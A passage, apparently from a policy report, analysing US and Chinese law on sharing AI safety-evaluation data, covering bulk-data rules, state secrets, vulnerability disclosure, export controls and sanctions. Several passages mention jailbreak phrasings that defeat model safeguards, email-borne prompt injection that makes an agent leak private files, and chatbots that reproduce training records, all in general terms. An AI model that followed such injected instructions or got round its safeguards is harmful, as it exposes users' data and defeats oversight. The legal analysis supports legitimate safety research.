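The restricted recipients include the Chinese government, any organization based in China, Hong Kong or Macau, and any foreign organization at least half owned by such bodies. They also include people who live in China and foreigners elsewhere who work for a Chinese organization. The rule therefore treats BAAI the same as an unlisted laboratory in Shanghai. A Chinese citizen working in California counts as a US person unless the department has individually designated them. The evaluator could let that employee read users' conversations without triggering the rule, even though showing them a controlled virus protocol would be a deemed export. Inviting someone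 from Shanghai to California just to collect the data would be illegal evasion.

### Paid and unpaid exchanges

The rule does not cover non-commercial transfers, even of a large file of Americans' medical conversations. It prohibits selling or licensing bulk data to a Chinese recipient. It allows hiring a Chinese supplier or employee, or accepting a Chinese investment, if the American party follows government security requirements that prevent the other party from accessing identifiable data. It prohibits these deals too if they involve human genetic or similar biological data.

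Two examples in the rule show how it applies to research. In one, an American and a researcher in a country such as China exchange bulk biological data for several months while they write a paper together. Neither pays the other, so the rule does not apply. In the other, a university in such a country gives an American a grant that requires the American to share data on US patients. The grant is a prohibited sale, even though both sides may regard it as ordinary research funding.

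The U.S. Department of Justice's *Data Security Program* (2025), the department's answers to common questions, adds that wanting to work together or write a joint paper does not normally amount to payment. It is less clear whether a strict swap would. A contract under which the Californian evaluator released each batch of transcripts only after Shanghai delivered one of equal value would look more like a trade than a joint paper does.

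If the Californian evaluator paid the Shanghai laboratory to grade American users' conversations, China's provisions would let the laboratory return them without any of the three procedures, as long as it added no Chinese personal information or important data. Under the US rule, however, the payment would make the arrangement a vendor agreement. If the conversations reached a bulk threshold, the evaluator would have to prevent the graders from accessing identifiable data.

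The rule does not prevent an American from receiving data from China. An American may also sell data to a British laboratory, but must get a written promise that the laboratory will not resell it to China, and must report any breach of that promise within 14 days of learning of it.

The rule can affect access to models as well as files. In one of its examples, a company sells Chinese customers access to a chatbot that can reproduce health records from its training data. The company breaks the rule if it knows, or should know, that the customers could extract bulk records this way. An evaluator who told a developer about a safeguard bypass that made its model reproduce patients' records would give the developer that knowledge.

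### Exemptions and penalties in the US rule

Data that is already lawfully available to the public is excluded, so a Chinese laboratory can use an open collection of chatbot conversations. Official US government business is exempt, which would cover an authorized exchange by CAISI. A federally funded researcher can rely on that exemption only if the grant directs or authorizes the particular transfer, so a grant that only pays for computers would not be enough.

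The rule exempts transfers under international agreements, including the US-China science and technology agreement of 1979, as amended and extended. The two laboratories would still have to show that the agreement authorized their exchange. The rule also exempts books, films and other expressive material, but not technical data. A finished report should qualify as a publication. Raw conversations are harder to classify, because users wrote them to express themselves but testers would be exchanging them as data.

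An American can apply for a license to make a prohibited transfer, but the U.S. Department of Justice presumes it will refuse. Civil fines can reach $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, and a willful violation can lead to 20 years in prison. The rule protects people who make honest mistakes more than many export rules do, because the department must show that the sender knew, or reasonably should have known, what it was doing. The rule was still in force in July 2026.

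A separate 2024 law bars data brokers from providing Americans' sensitive data to China or to companies under Chinese control. It applies to any amount of such data, including private communications. The Federal Trade Commission enforces it only against companies that pass on data they did not collect themselves. An evaluator that received users' conversations from a developer would need to check whether sharing them would make it a data broker.

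China could respond to the American restrictions under Article 26 of its Data Security Law, which allows reciprocal measures against countries that discriminate against China in trade or investment involving data.

### The same transcripts in both directions

Suppose the Californian evaluator and the Shanghai laboratory each hold two sets of transcripts. One contains prompts written by testers and a model's replies, with no information about real people. The other contains conversations with 20,000 users in the holder's own country, along with their names, email addresses and IP addresses, and 3,000 of these users describe a health problem. Neither set includes important data or controlled technology, and neither side has sent any other personal data abroad this year.

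The testers' transcripts are easy to send in both directions under these rules. The sender in Shanghai can use the exemption for academic cooperation. The US rule does not apply, even if the evaluator sells the transcripts, because they contain no personal data.

The law on selling AI training data to China may become stricter. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) objects to American firms selling specialist training data to Chinese laboratories and argues that the government could use existing law to stop the sales. A set of difficult tasks with expert answers can serve as either a test or training material, so a ban on selling training data could easily affect tests too.

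The users' conversations are harder to send from Shanghai. Because 3,000 people mention their health, the laboratory needs a standard contract or certification, and it must also meet its duties on notice, consent and impact assessment. If the number were 10,000, it would need a security assessment. These requirements apply whether or not the Californian evaluator pays for the conversations.

Whether the evaluator can send the conversations in the other direction probably depends on payment. The bulk-data rule allows it to share them without payment for a joint paper, although its promises to users and its contract with the developer may still prevent this. If it sells them, the threshold for mixed data applies. The 3,000 health descriptions and the 20,000 sets of identifiers would each fall below their own thresholds, but together they are subject to the lower one, which is 10,000. The identifiers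 exceed it, so the sale is probably prohibited.

| What the sender shares | Shanghai to California, paid or unpaid | California to Shanghai, unpaid joint research | California to Shanghai, sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers' transcripts | Exempt | Rule does not apply | Rule does not apply |
| All 20,000 users' conversations | Standard contract or certification | Rule does not apply | Probably prohibited |
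| The same, with codes in place of names and addresses | Standard contract or certification | Rule does not apply | Probably prohibited |
| The 17,000 conversations that do not mention health | Exempt from the three procedures | Rule does not apply | Allowed, because the file is below the threshold |
| All 20,000, with identities permanently removed | Exempt | Rule does not apply | Allowed, because only 3,000 people's health data remains |
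| A score calculated from the conversations | Exempt | Rule does not apply | Rule does not apply |

### Removing or combining personal data

Under China's Personal Information Protection Law, anonymized information is no longer personal information, but it counts as anonymized only if nobody can identify the person or reverse the process. Replacing each name with a code does not meet that standard, because whoever holds the key can restore the names.

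Free text is particularly hard to anonymize. A user may never give a name but mention a rare disease, a small town and a job at its only hospital. A program that deletes names and phone numbers would leave those details in the transcript. The laboratory would need someone to read the conversations, and even then it could not be sure whether a recipient could identify users by comparing the transcripts with other records.

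Anonymization helps less under the US rule, which covers bulk data even if it is anonymized or encrypted. The Justice Department reasons that a foreign government may be able to identify people by combining large datasets. In the example, anonymization works only because it removes the identifiers and leaves health data about 3,000 people, too few to count as bulk. If 12,000 users had described their health, the evaluator could not sell the anonymized conversations to Shanghai.

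Sending fewer conversations can work better. A sample of 500 would fall below the US threshold of 10,000 for this kind of file, provided the evaluator did not market it as data about government workers. A smaller sample helps the Shanghai laboratory only if it leaves out all the sensitive conversations, because sending even one requires a contract or certification.

Conclusions about the model are the safest results to share. "The model gave dangerous advice in 4% of conversations about medication" describes no individual, so it is not personal information in China and should fall outside the US rule. Detailed breakdowns are less certain to be exempt. The Justice Department's guidance does not automatically exclude aggregated bulk data, and a table of illnesses by age and town could contain cells that cover only one person.

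The two laboratories could also ask their testers to write new prompts based on the kinds of requests users make, without copying anyone's details. These would count as testers' transcripts, so either laboratory could send them to the other. They would show how each model responds to such requests, but the laboratories would have to send separate totals to show how often real users make them.

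## China's secrecy, vulnerability-reporting and technology-export rules

A file with no personal information and no important data can leave China without going through any of the internet regulator's three procedures, but other Chinese laws may still stop it. Suppose the Shanghai laboratory wants to send the Californian evaluator its judgment that the Chinese model is under both risk thresholds, the transcript that exposes an unknown flaw in widely used office software, and the phrasing that gets past its own model's safeguards. Secrecy law matters most for the judgment, and the rules on software vulnerabilities for the transcript. It is unclear which rules cover the phrasing.

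### Who decides what is a state secret

The National People's Congress' revised *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) took effect on May 1, 2024. It defines state secrets as matters with a "vital bearing on national security and interests" that officials have identified through legal procedures and that only a limited number of people may know. They can concern science and technology as well as defense and diplomacy. Secrets normally last up to 30, 20 or 10 years, depending on which of three levels they fall into.

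A sensitive test result becomes a state secret only when someone with the authority to classify it does so. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024), which compares the old and new Chinese texts, shows who has that authority. Central and provincial government bodies, and organizations they authorize, can classify at all three levels, and city governments can use the lower two. Inside each organization, the person handling the matter proposes a level, and the head or someone the head has appointed approves it.

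The Shanghai laboratory might have to treat its results as secret even if it had no authority to classify anything. If it tested the model for a ministry that had classified the project, it would have to apply the ministry's classification to any secrets arising from the work. If it thought only a higher body could classify some of its results, it would have to protect those results immediately and ask that body to decide. The national or provincial secrecy department settles doubtful cases.

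Officials classify information using catalogues for each field. The National Administration of State Secrets Protection's *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025), the current rules on classification, require these catalogues to give each secret item's name, its level, how long it stays secret and who may know it. But under the law, officials publish the catalogues only "within a relevant range". The Californian evaluator therefore may be unable to check whether a catalogue lists AI test results, and may have to rely on what the laboratory says.

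The law also requires government bodies and organizations that handle state secrets to review information before they publish it. This adds a step even for a harmless score, but Chinese institutions still publish results. In October 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, announced the first results of its tests of AI agents that look for software flaws. A system from the security company 360 met all 12 requirements, covering areas such as accuracy and autonomy, according to Sina's *中国信通院发布AI漏洞挖掘能力标尺，360图龙锋全国首个通过评估* (2026).

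If a Chinese laboratory's evaluation findings were classified, the laboratory could not freely send them to the United States. The 2010 version of China's state secrets law required approval from a national or provincial department and a confidentiality agreement with the foreign recipient. The 2024 version refers only to "relevant state regulations" and no longer sets out the procedure itself.

### Work secrets and pooled information

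Even an unclassified judgment could be a work secret. The 2024 revision uses this term for information that government bodies and organizations handling state secrets produce or obtain in their work, if it is not a state secret but leaking it would have "certain adverse effects". They must protect such information under separate rules, which the law leaves for officials to write.

The legislature loosened the definition of a work secret while revising the bill. According to NPC Observer's chart, the October 2023 draft covered information whose leak would obstruct an organization's work or harm national security or the public interest. It also required the organization to designate the information as a work secret. The final text does not specify the harm or mention designation. A manager at a state laboratory could therefore reasonably worry that an embarrassing test result is a work secret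 even if nobody has marked it as one.

*Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* (Geotechnopolit, 2024) defends the provision on work secrets but admits that it creates "a more ambiguous area". It notes that Chinese civil servants have had to keep work secrets since a 2005 law, and that the US government has a similar category, Controlled Unclassified Information. It argues that Chinese legislators often write in general terms so that later regulations can fill in the details, and that the duty falls on officials, not private companies.

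That argument helps a private developer more than a state-backed laboratory. The result would probably not be a work secret if Zhipu tested its own model for its own purposes, but it probably could be if the Shanghai laboratory tested the same model at a ministry's request. In that case, the laboratory would be wise to ask the ministry before sharing even the conclusion.

The revision also covers information that is harmless in pieces but sensitive when combined. Secrecy departments must set up ways to prevent leaks through combined or cross-referenced data, and organizations must take extra care of data that becomes a state secret when combined. For example, each of the laboratory's 40 cyber tasks might reveal little, but detailed results from all 40 could show which kinds of Chinese industrial software are easiest to break into.

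An exchange that lasts for years is more likely to run into this problem than a single report. A laboratory might send a harmless table every month until the tables together revealed something secret, and the law has no test for when that happens. American officials can also classify a compilation of unclassified facts, so two laboratories that compare results regularly would have to consider this risk in both countries.

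The official reason for the revision is that technology has made secrets harder to protect. In an interview translated by Geotechnopolit, the head of China's secrecy administration cited big data, cloud computing and AI, and said the law would protect secrets and make lawful disclosure easier. The revision also sets some limits on secrecy. Organizations must review their secrets every year, and under the 2025 rules, officials must classify as little as possible.

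Officials can face discipline for classifying too much or too little if the consequences are serious. But someone who wrongly releases a state secret may face criminal charges, so officials who are unsure will probably choose secrecy. Official publicity encourages this caution. *保守国家秘密，没有 “局外人”* (Ren, 2026), an article for China's annual national security education day, argues that secrecy work should extend wherever national security does.

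Foreign companies' lawyers worry about how the categories overlap. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* warns that ordinary business data could count as a state secret, a work secret or important data, especially if it relates to government agencies or state-owned companies. Baker McKenzie's *China further enhances state secrets protection* says the revision gives secrecy officials wider powers to seize files and question people, but according to Geotechnopolit, a 2014 regulation had already given them many of these powers.

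### The Counter-Espionage Law

The Counter-Espionage Law can cover unclassified information. Since July 2023, its definition of espionage has included stealing, buying or illegally providing "other documents, data, materials, and items related to national security and interests", in addition to state secrets and intelligence. The foreign party can be any organization or individual, such as a nonprofit in California, and need not be a spy agency.

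The word "illegally" is an important limit, because a laboratory does not commit espionage by sending a result it is entitled to send. But the law does not define "national security and interests", and a model's ability to attack computer networks plainly relates to national security. A cautious lawyer could not rule out that the law covers a detailed transcript of a cyber evaluation, although it would be far-fetched to apply it to a published benchmark score.

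Enforcement has made the vagueness more worrying. In the spring of 2023, shortly before the new definition took effect, Chinese authorities investigated several consulting firms that gathered information for foreign clients. Geotechnopolit, which argues that foreigners exaggerate the dangers of China's security laws, accepts that such investigations are a reason for concern. The cases show that officials will act against people who supply information abroad, but none of the firms was an AI evaluator, so it is unclear how officials would treat an exchange of safety tests.

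### Reporting a software flaw

The rules on software flaws are much more precise. China's industry ministry, internet regulator and police ministry issued them in July 2021, and they took effect that September. They cover vulnerabilities in "network products", which include hardware and software.

The heaviest duties fall on the company that provides the product. Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, a summary for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, set out what it must do when it learns of a flaw:

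1. Check the flaw immediately, and work out how serious it is and whom it affects.
2. Report it to the industry ministry's vulnerability platform within two days.
3. Tell the supplier if the flaw is in a component that another company made.
4. Repair it promptly, and tell users if they need to install an update or protect themselves in some other way.

People who find flaws in someone else's product do not have the same duty; the rules only encourage them to tell the provider and several official databases. Accounts in English sometimes miss this difference. For example, *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (Schneier, 2021), a post on an American security expert's blog, includes the claim that anyone in China who finds a vulnerability must tell the government.

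In practice, the ministry seems to expect more than the text requires. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used by companies around the world, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the program. The ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly told the ministry too. Alibaba Cloud may have had separate duties as a partner, but other Chinese companies could easily conclude that they should report every serious flaw they find.

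The rules restrict what finders may send abroad before a flaw is public:

| Who receives the undisclosed details | Position under the 2021 rules |
|---|---|
| The product's provider, in China or abroad | Allowed and encouraged |
| The Chinese ministry's platform | Encouraged for finders, compulsory for the provider |
| Any other foreign organization or person | Prohibited |

The Shanghai laboratory could therefore tell the maker of the office software about the flaw recorded in its transcript, even if the maker is American. It could not send the same details to the Californian evaluator until the flaw was public. The US exception for vulnerability disclosure makes a similar distinction.

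The laboratory also can't publish the flaw early to get around the ban. It must normally wait until the provider has taken steps to repair the product. If it thinks earlier publication is necessary, it must assess the risk with the provider and report to the industry and police ministries. It must publish advice on fixing the flaw at the same time as the flaw itself, and it needs police approval to publish during major national events. A separate ban on providing tools designed for attacks may still apply after disclosure, so the laboratory would be wise to remove working attack code from the transcript before sending it.

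Finders who cause serious harm or refuse to correct a violation face fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000). The authorities can also fine the individuals responsible and suspend or close the business. They can fine a provider up to 500,000 yuan for breaching its own duties.

This could affect most of the 2,436 flaws in open-source projects listed in Z.ai's public disclosure ledger, *披露账本*. The total is the same as in the GLM-5.3 field trial. When Z.ai counted the flaws, it had made only 53 public. It could share the other 2,383 with the projects' maintainers but not with CAISI, although it may be hard to decide who counts as the provider of a project with hundreds of volunteers. Z.ai still published the totals, including a count of 1,097 flaws it rated critical or high in severity.

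Schneier sees the ban on telling foreigners about flaws as a way to stop the trade in cyberweapons, since researchers can still warn the companies that need to fix them. Critics worry more about what the government does with the reports, because the two-day deadline means the state may learn of a flaw before anyone has fixed it. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* lists that deadline among the controversial parts. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules had probably helped Chinese state hackers use more previously unknown flaws. The timing is consistent with this, but it does not show that hackers got any particular flaw from the ministry.

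The deadline also affects Americans who report flaws to Chinese developers. If the Californian evaluator privately told Zhipu about a flaw in its software, Zhipu would have two days to tell the ministry. The evaluator should therefore assume that any flaw it reports to a Chinese company will reach the Chinese government.

### Whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability

The vulnerability-reporting rules cover a flaw in ordinary software even if an AI model found it, because they apply however the flaw was discovered. It is much less clear whether they cover a weakness in a model's safeguards, since they predate ChatGPT and do not mention AI models.

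A lawyer could argue that a chatbot is software used over a network, so a phrasing that defeats its protections is a vulnerability in a network product. Another could reply that the model has answered a question it should have refused, but there is no programming error to repair, and the developer may never be able to block every such phrasing. An attack that hides instructions in an email to make an AI agent hand over private files is closer to an ordinary software flaw, because the effect on the user is the same.

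Chinese institutions have started to collect reports of flaws in AI products. CAICT opened a database for these reports in December 2025 under the ministry's guidance, according to a news item reposted by Webull (2025). In April 2026 another official database reported a surge in AI-related flaws over ten days (Trivium China's *China’s vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026)). A "national AI security vulnerability database" named its first supporting companies in September, including the security firm Venustech (Sina's *启明星辰入选国家人工智能安全漏洞库首批技术支撑单位* (2026)).

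These databases show that officials think AI products can have vulnerabilities. They do not settle how the rules apply to the Shanghai laboratory's phrasing, because a flaw in an AI product can also be an ordinary bug in the software around the model. Official guidance with two or three examples, such as a hidden instruction in an email and a question about a virus, would remove much of the doubt.

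If the phrasing counts as a vulnerability, the model's provider must report it within two days, and the laboratory may not send the wording to the Californian evaluator. But if the phrasing also works on an American model, the laboratory could send it directly to that model's developer, as the provider of the affected product. If the phrasing does not count as a vulnerability, the vulnerability rules do not restrict it. In either case, the laboratory could probably say that a jailbreak worked in 60% of attempts, as long as it withheld the wording and technique.

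Chinese officials can also warn the public about an American product without contacting anyone in the United States. According to the headline of Securities Times' *工信部发布关于防范AI编程工具Claude Code安全后门隐患的风险提示*, the industry ministry issued a warning about a security backdoor risk in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

### Technology export controls

China's Export Control Law has been in force since December 2020. A study by Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues for a research network funded by the Dutch government explains that the law covers transferring controlled items out of China and providing related services to foreigners. Controlled items include military goods, goods with both civilian and military uses, and technical documents about them. Like the American rules on deemed exports, the law can apply when a Chinese citizen or organization gives a controlled item to a foreigner inside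 China.

An older system uses a catalogue of technologies whose export is either banned or restricted, meaning that it requires a license. In August 2020 the Commerce Ministry added several kinds of AI to the restricted list, including interfaces that understand speech and algorithms that choose content for individual users. Many observers linked the change to American pressure on TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's US business. Neither of these two entries describes a way of testing a model for dangerous abilities.

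The cybersecurity entries are more likely to apply. The same revision restricted certain techniques for discovering software vulnerabilities, and a cyber evaluation may include instructions that help a model find them. A prompt that guides a model through a new way of searching code for flaws might need a license, but a rule giving each model three attempts per task almost certainly would not. The ministry has revised the catalogue since 2020, so the laboratory would have to check the current wording.

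Applying for a license could also delay discussions between the laboratory and the evaluator. An exporter of restricted technology needs preliminary approval before it begins substantive negotiations with the foreign recipient. If the laboratory's method fell under one of the entries, the laboratory might have to approach the authorities before it and the evaluator had worked out what each wanted to send.

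China has used its controls more selectively than their wording allows. Qiao-Franco and colleagues say the categories are broad enough to cover almost any advanced technology, but find that measures related to AI and computing have focused on semiconductors, data exports and minerals. They also find that universities do not face the same restrictions as companies, because the government wants to keep research open where that suits its goals. Chinese developers regularly publish the weights of their strongest models, which suggests that officials do not treat everything about an AI model as restricted technology.

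That leaves the government free to change which exports it controls. Its new controls on strategic materials in October 2025 surprised foreign governments and companies that were used to seeing China as a target of export controls. A laboratory that now shares test methods without a license might later find that officials have added them to the catalogue.

A laboratory that tests another company's model also has to consider trade secrets. New Chinese trade-secret rules took effect on June 1, 2026, and cover data, algorithms and code. According to Digital Watch's *China tightens controls on technology leaks with updated secrecy laws* (2026), the rules extend protection beyond China's borders. If a Chinese developer let the laboratory test an unreleased model in confidence, the laboratory would need the developer's consent to share what it learned, even if no government rule restricted the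 result.

### Countermeasures against American organizations

China also restricts dealings with particular foreign organizations, much as the United States does with its Entity List. On June 22, 2026, two weeks after the Pentagon expanded its 1260H list, the Chinese government announced measures against 56 American entities. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) describes the measures as a likely response to that expansion.

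The Commerce Ministry barred ten companies, mostly in defense, drones and rare earths, from receiving Chinese goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The ban applies to suppliers in any country, so if a Chinese test method fell under these controls, the Californian evaluator could not pass it on to any of the ten, such as the drone maker Teal Drones. The Finance Ministry separately stopped Chinese government bodies from buying products made by the other 46 entities, which include Lockheed Martin and the military AI company Shield AI.

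Neither measure affects an ordinary AI evaluator. Arnold & Porter notes that China chose industries in which the two countries already traded very little, and suggests that China wanted to avoid a serious escalation. The list also left out the leading American AI developers, although the Pentagon had listed some of China's.

Other Chinese countermeasures can cut off information directly. In October 2025 the Commerce Ministry added TechInsights, a Canadian firm known for taking apart Chinese chips and publishing its findings, to its Unreliable Entity List. The ministry barred people and organizations in China from cooperating with the firm, including by sending it data or sensitive information. An American group that tests Chinese models and publishes their weaknesses does similar work. If the ministry listed such a group on the same terms, a Chinese laboratory could not send it even an overall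 test score.

Such measures can change with relations between the governments. China lifted or suspended many of its 2025 measures against American companies after the Busan meeting, but announced the June 2026 measures less than eight months later. The laboratory would have to check the lists before each transfer, as its American partner has to check the Entity List.

### Safety assessments filed before launch

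Chinese developers already give the government the results of safety assessments. Rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 require a company to complete an assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the Chinese public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. In practice, the requirement covers most public chatbots.

A national standard explains how to do the tests. The developer prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. The developer also prepares a set of questions the model should refuse and another it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first set and no more than 5% of a sample from the second.

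Most of the 31 risks concern what a model says, such as politically forbidden material, discrimination or false information. A model could pass easily and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. The Californian evaluator would learn from the scores how reliably a Chinese model refuses certain questions, but little about whether it had crossed a biology or cyber threshold.

The internet regulator publishes the names of registered services and their developers, but not the assessments. Officials and outside reviewers who see an assessment must keep any trade secrets in it confidential. The 2023 rules do not forbid a developer from publishing its own scores, so it could probably send them abroad if they contained no secrets other than trade secrets.

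A developer would have more reason to withhold the questions, because a list of what a Chinese chatbot must refuse also shows what the government considers politically dangerous. Sending that list to an American organization could cause trouble for the company even if no rule clearly prohibited it.

The government may eventually ask developers for more. A revision of China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, commits the state to strengthening the monitoring and assessment of AI risks (Jin 2026, *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行*). The new article is very general and does not specify what developers must test. If regulators use it to require tests of cyber or biological abilities, they will collect results much more useful to an American evaluator, but they may also be more inclined to keep those results secret.

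## Risks to researchers who collaborate

Suppose the Californian evaluator and the Shanghai laboratory write a joint paper on how often their models refuse dangerous requests. The paper contains no jailbreaks, private test questions or personal data, and they plan to publish all of it. They could probably exchange drafts without a license from either government, but the project could still fail if conference organizers misread a sanctions list, if a co-author's university worried about losing a federal grant, or if the laboratory's staff thought the contact would hurt their careers.

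### The NeurIPS dispute of March 2026

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), run by a foundation in San Diego, is among the most prestigious in AI. Its track for evaluations and datasets makes it a natural place for testers from both countries to publish their methods. In 2025, China overtook the United States in the number of papers presented there, according to an analysis cited by The Wire China.

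On March 23, 2026, the NeurIPS foundation released the handbook for its December conference in Sydney and announced that it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organizations. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that NeurIPS had never before explicitly tied submissions to US sanctions.

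The handbook linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the Treasury that administers sanctions. The tool covers both the strict Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list and lists with much lighter restrictions, including one of Chinese companies whose shares Americans may not buy. Because the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk were in the database, their researchers appeared to be banned, even though investment restrictions do not prevent anyone from reviewing a company's papers.

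On March 25, the China Computer Federation, a professional body, called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to the conference and reviewing for it. Some Chinese scientists turned down invitations to help oversee the reviews. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no connection to a listed institution, also refused to referee any papers, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

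The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest body for scientists and engineers, accused NeurIPS of introducing "political hegemony into academic exchanges". On March 27, CAST stopped accepting applications for funding to attend the conference.

NeurIPS reversed the policy later that day. Baptista reported for Reuters that the corrected rule restored the conference's earlier practice of excluding only organizations on the SDN list. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said it had never intended to restrict anyone beyond what the law required. That may well be true, but the boycott probably explains why the organizers found and fixed the mistake within four days.

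The lists are easy to confuse. Tang (2026), in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, described the original policy as a ban on entities on the SDN list, which includes about 873 Chinese entities. An automated summary on Caixin's page wrongly put Huawei and SenseTime on that list. Even the corrected policy, NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, mistakenly places OFAC, which is part of the Treasury, in the State Department.

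Under the corrected policy, NeurIPS rejects submissions from SDNs and from anyone it reasonably believes to represent or be affiliated with one. It considers papers from organizations on OFAC's other lists. The policy does not mention the Commerce Department's Entity List, so BAAI and Zhipu can submit papers even though both are on it.

CAST did not change its position after the apology. Its penalty is narrower than some reports suggested. Under CAST's *Statement* (2026), researchers applying for CAST-funded projects cannot list papers accepted by NeurIPS 2026 among their representative achievements. CAST still recognizes the papers' academic influence if Chinese scientific societies evaluate them.

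The effect on researchers may go beyond the written penalty. A Chinese scientist who had helped run past NeurIPS reviews told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" in China and damage their careers. An American evaluator with a Chinese co-author might therefore have to choose another conference, even though both countries' laws allow them to publish at NeurIPS.

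### What sanctions law requires of a publisher

Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Morgan Lewis' *OFAC Signals Policy Change on Holding Conferences with Sanctioned Speakers* (2024) explains that Congress amended the act in 1988 so that presidents could not use it to ban the import or export of "informational materials", and broadened the exemption in 1994. A publisher can therefore send a finished journal almost anywhere.

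Reviewing or editing a paper is more difficult because OFAC can treat either as a service to the author. In 2003, it ruled that American publishers could not even correct grammar and spelling in manuscripts from certain embargoed countries. It reversed that ruling in April 2004 for the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body and publisher. The Scientist's *US reverses journal embargo* reports that the new decision allowed the IEEE's usual peer review and copy editing, but left it unclear whether publishers that edit differently could rely on it.

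That decision concerned embargoed countries, not people on the SDN list. In *Trade sanctions*, the publisher Elsevier interprets the exemption for informational materials as covering journal sales but not peer review. It reviews papers from most embargoed countries under separate general licenses, which do not let it serve authors who are SDNs. The corrected NeurIPS policy is therefore fairly ordinary.

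OFAC has sometimes allowed more than organizations expected. In 2022, a US nonprofit asked it for permission to invite several sanctioned speakers to a conference in Beirut. OFAC refused, the nonprofit sued, and in November 2024 OFAC decided that the invitations needed no permission. Hogan Lovells stresses in *OFAC takes the position that certain kinds of SDN participation* that the decision was narrow. The event was for political dialogue, and the nonprofit did not pay the speakers, train them or cover their travel.

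The nonprofit waited more than two years and went to court before it learned that it could hold the event as planned. Few conference organizers would do the same for one speaker. Yasser Roudi, a professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS could at least tell researchers whether it had asked OFAC for exemptions.

### The IEEE's restriction on Huawei reviewers

The IEEE made a similar mistake in 2019, after the Commerce Department added Huawei and 68 affiliates to the Entity List on May 16. Within a week, the IEEE issued a statement on what Huawei employees could do, and it told journal editors not to use them as reviewers. A screenshot of the instruction spread on Chinese social media, and the China Computer Federation suspended its dealings with the IEEE, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *IEEE Lifts Restriction on Huawei Employees*.

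The IEEE lifted the ban on June 2 after the Commerce Department clarified that export controls did not cover its publishing work. The IEEE said it had imposed the ban "to protect our volunteers and our members from legal risk". It had a better justification than NeurIPS, because it had been unclear whether showing a reviewer an unpublished paper counted as exporting technology.

The replacement guidance, IEEE (2019), is still useful for AI evaluators because it covers employees of any organization on the Entity List. Those employees could submit and review papers, speak at open conferences and vote in leadership meetings. They could join technical discussions by email only if these were open or had a public archive. The IEEE gave no assurance about private conversations and told its members to consult their own lawyers.

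Under that guidance, a BAAI researcher could review the Californian evaluator's paper for an IEEE journal. If the two met at a conference and the evaluator began to explain an unpublished prompting technique, the guidance would not cover the conversation.

Organizations have reason to be stricter than the law requires, because they risk a fine or prosecution if they wrongly include a Chinese reviewer, but usually only complaints if they wrongly exclude one. A conference run largely by volunteers may also have nobody who can distinguish a ban on investment from a ban on all dealings.

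In both disputes, Chinese scientists responded to exclusion with boycotts, and the organizers soon corrected the rule. A small American nonprofit that turns down a call with BAAI faces no such pressure, and its staff may never find out that the call was legal.

### The China Initiative and inquiries by Congress

The Justice Department started its China Initiative in November 2018 to counter economic espionage. The initiative's cases against academics often concerned undisclosed Chinese jobs or funding rather than stolen secrets. In January 2021, for example, federal agents arrested Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on charges of hiding Chinese ties from a US funding agency. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later.

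The Justice Department's China Initiative ended up mainly targeting scholars of Chinese heritage, according to The Wire China. The department closed the program in February 2022, saying the program had fed a harmful perception of bias, but continued to prosecute espionage.

The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022, around the end of the Justice Department's China Initiative. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 65% worried about collaborating with China. People who were already worried may have been more likely to respond. The survey also covered all fields of science and dates from the end of the program, so it does not measure how AI testers feel now.

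Congress has since pressured universities directly. In May 2024, the House committee on competition with China questioned Georgia Tech about an institute it ran in Shenzhen with Tianjin University, which is on the Entity List. In September, Georgia Tech announced that it was withdrawing. The listing had not by itself made the institute illegal, but the university decided it could no longer defend the partnership.

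Some lawmakers want to ban certain collaborations. Moolenaar's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025) would have denied federal research money to scientists whose collaborators are affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity". The House passed this measure, the SAFE Research Act, but Congress left it out of the final defense law. A bill that Moolenaar and Senator Banks promoted in 2026 would stop federally funded institutions from writing papers, sharing data or exchanging staff with listed organizations, according to Newswav's *US lawmakers push bill to block China from accessing American research funds*.

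A proposed law can deter researchers before anyone votes on it. A professor with a laboratory to fund might decide against a two-year testing project that is legal when it starts, because the law could pass and make the project a reason to lose funding before it finishes.

### Conditions on American research money

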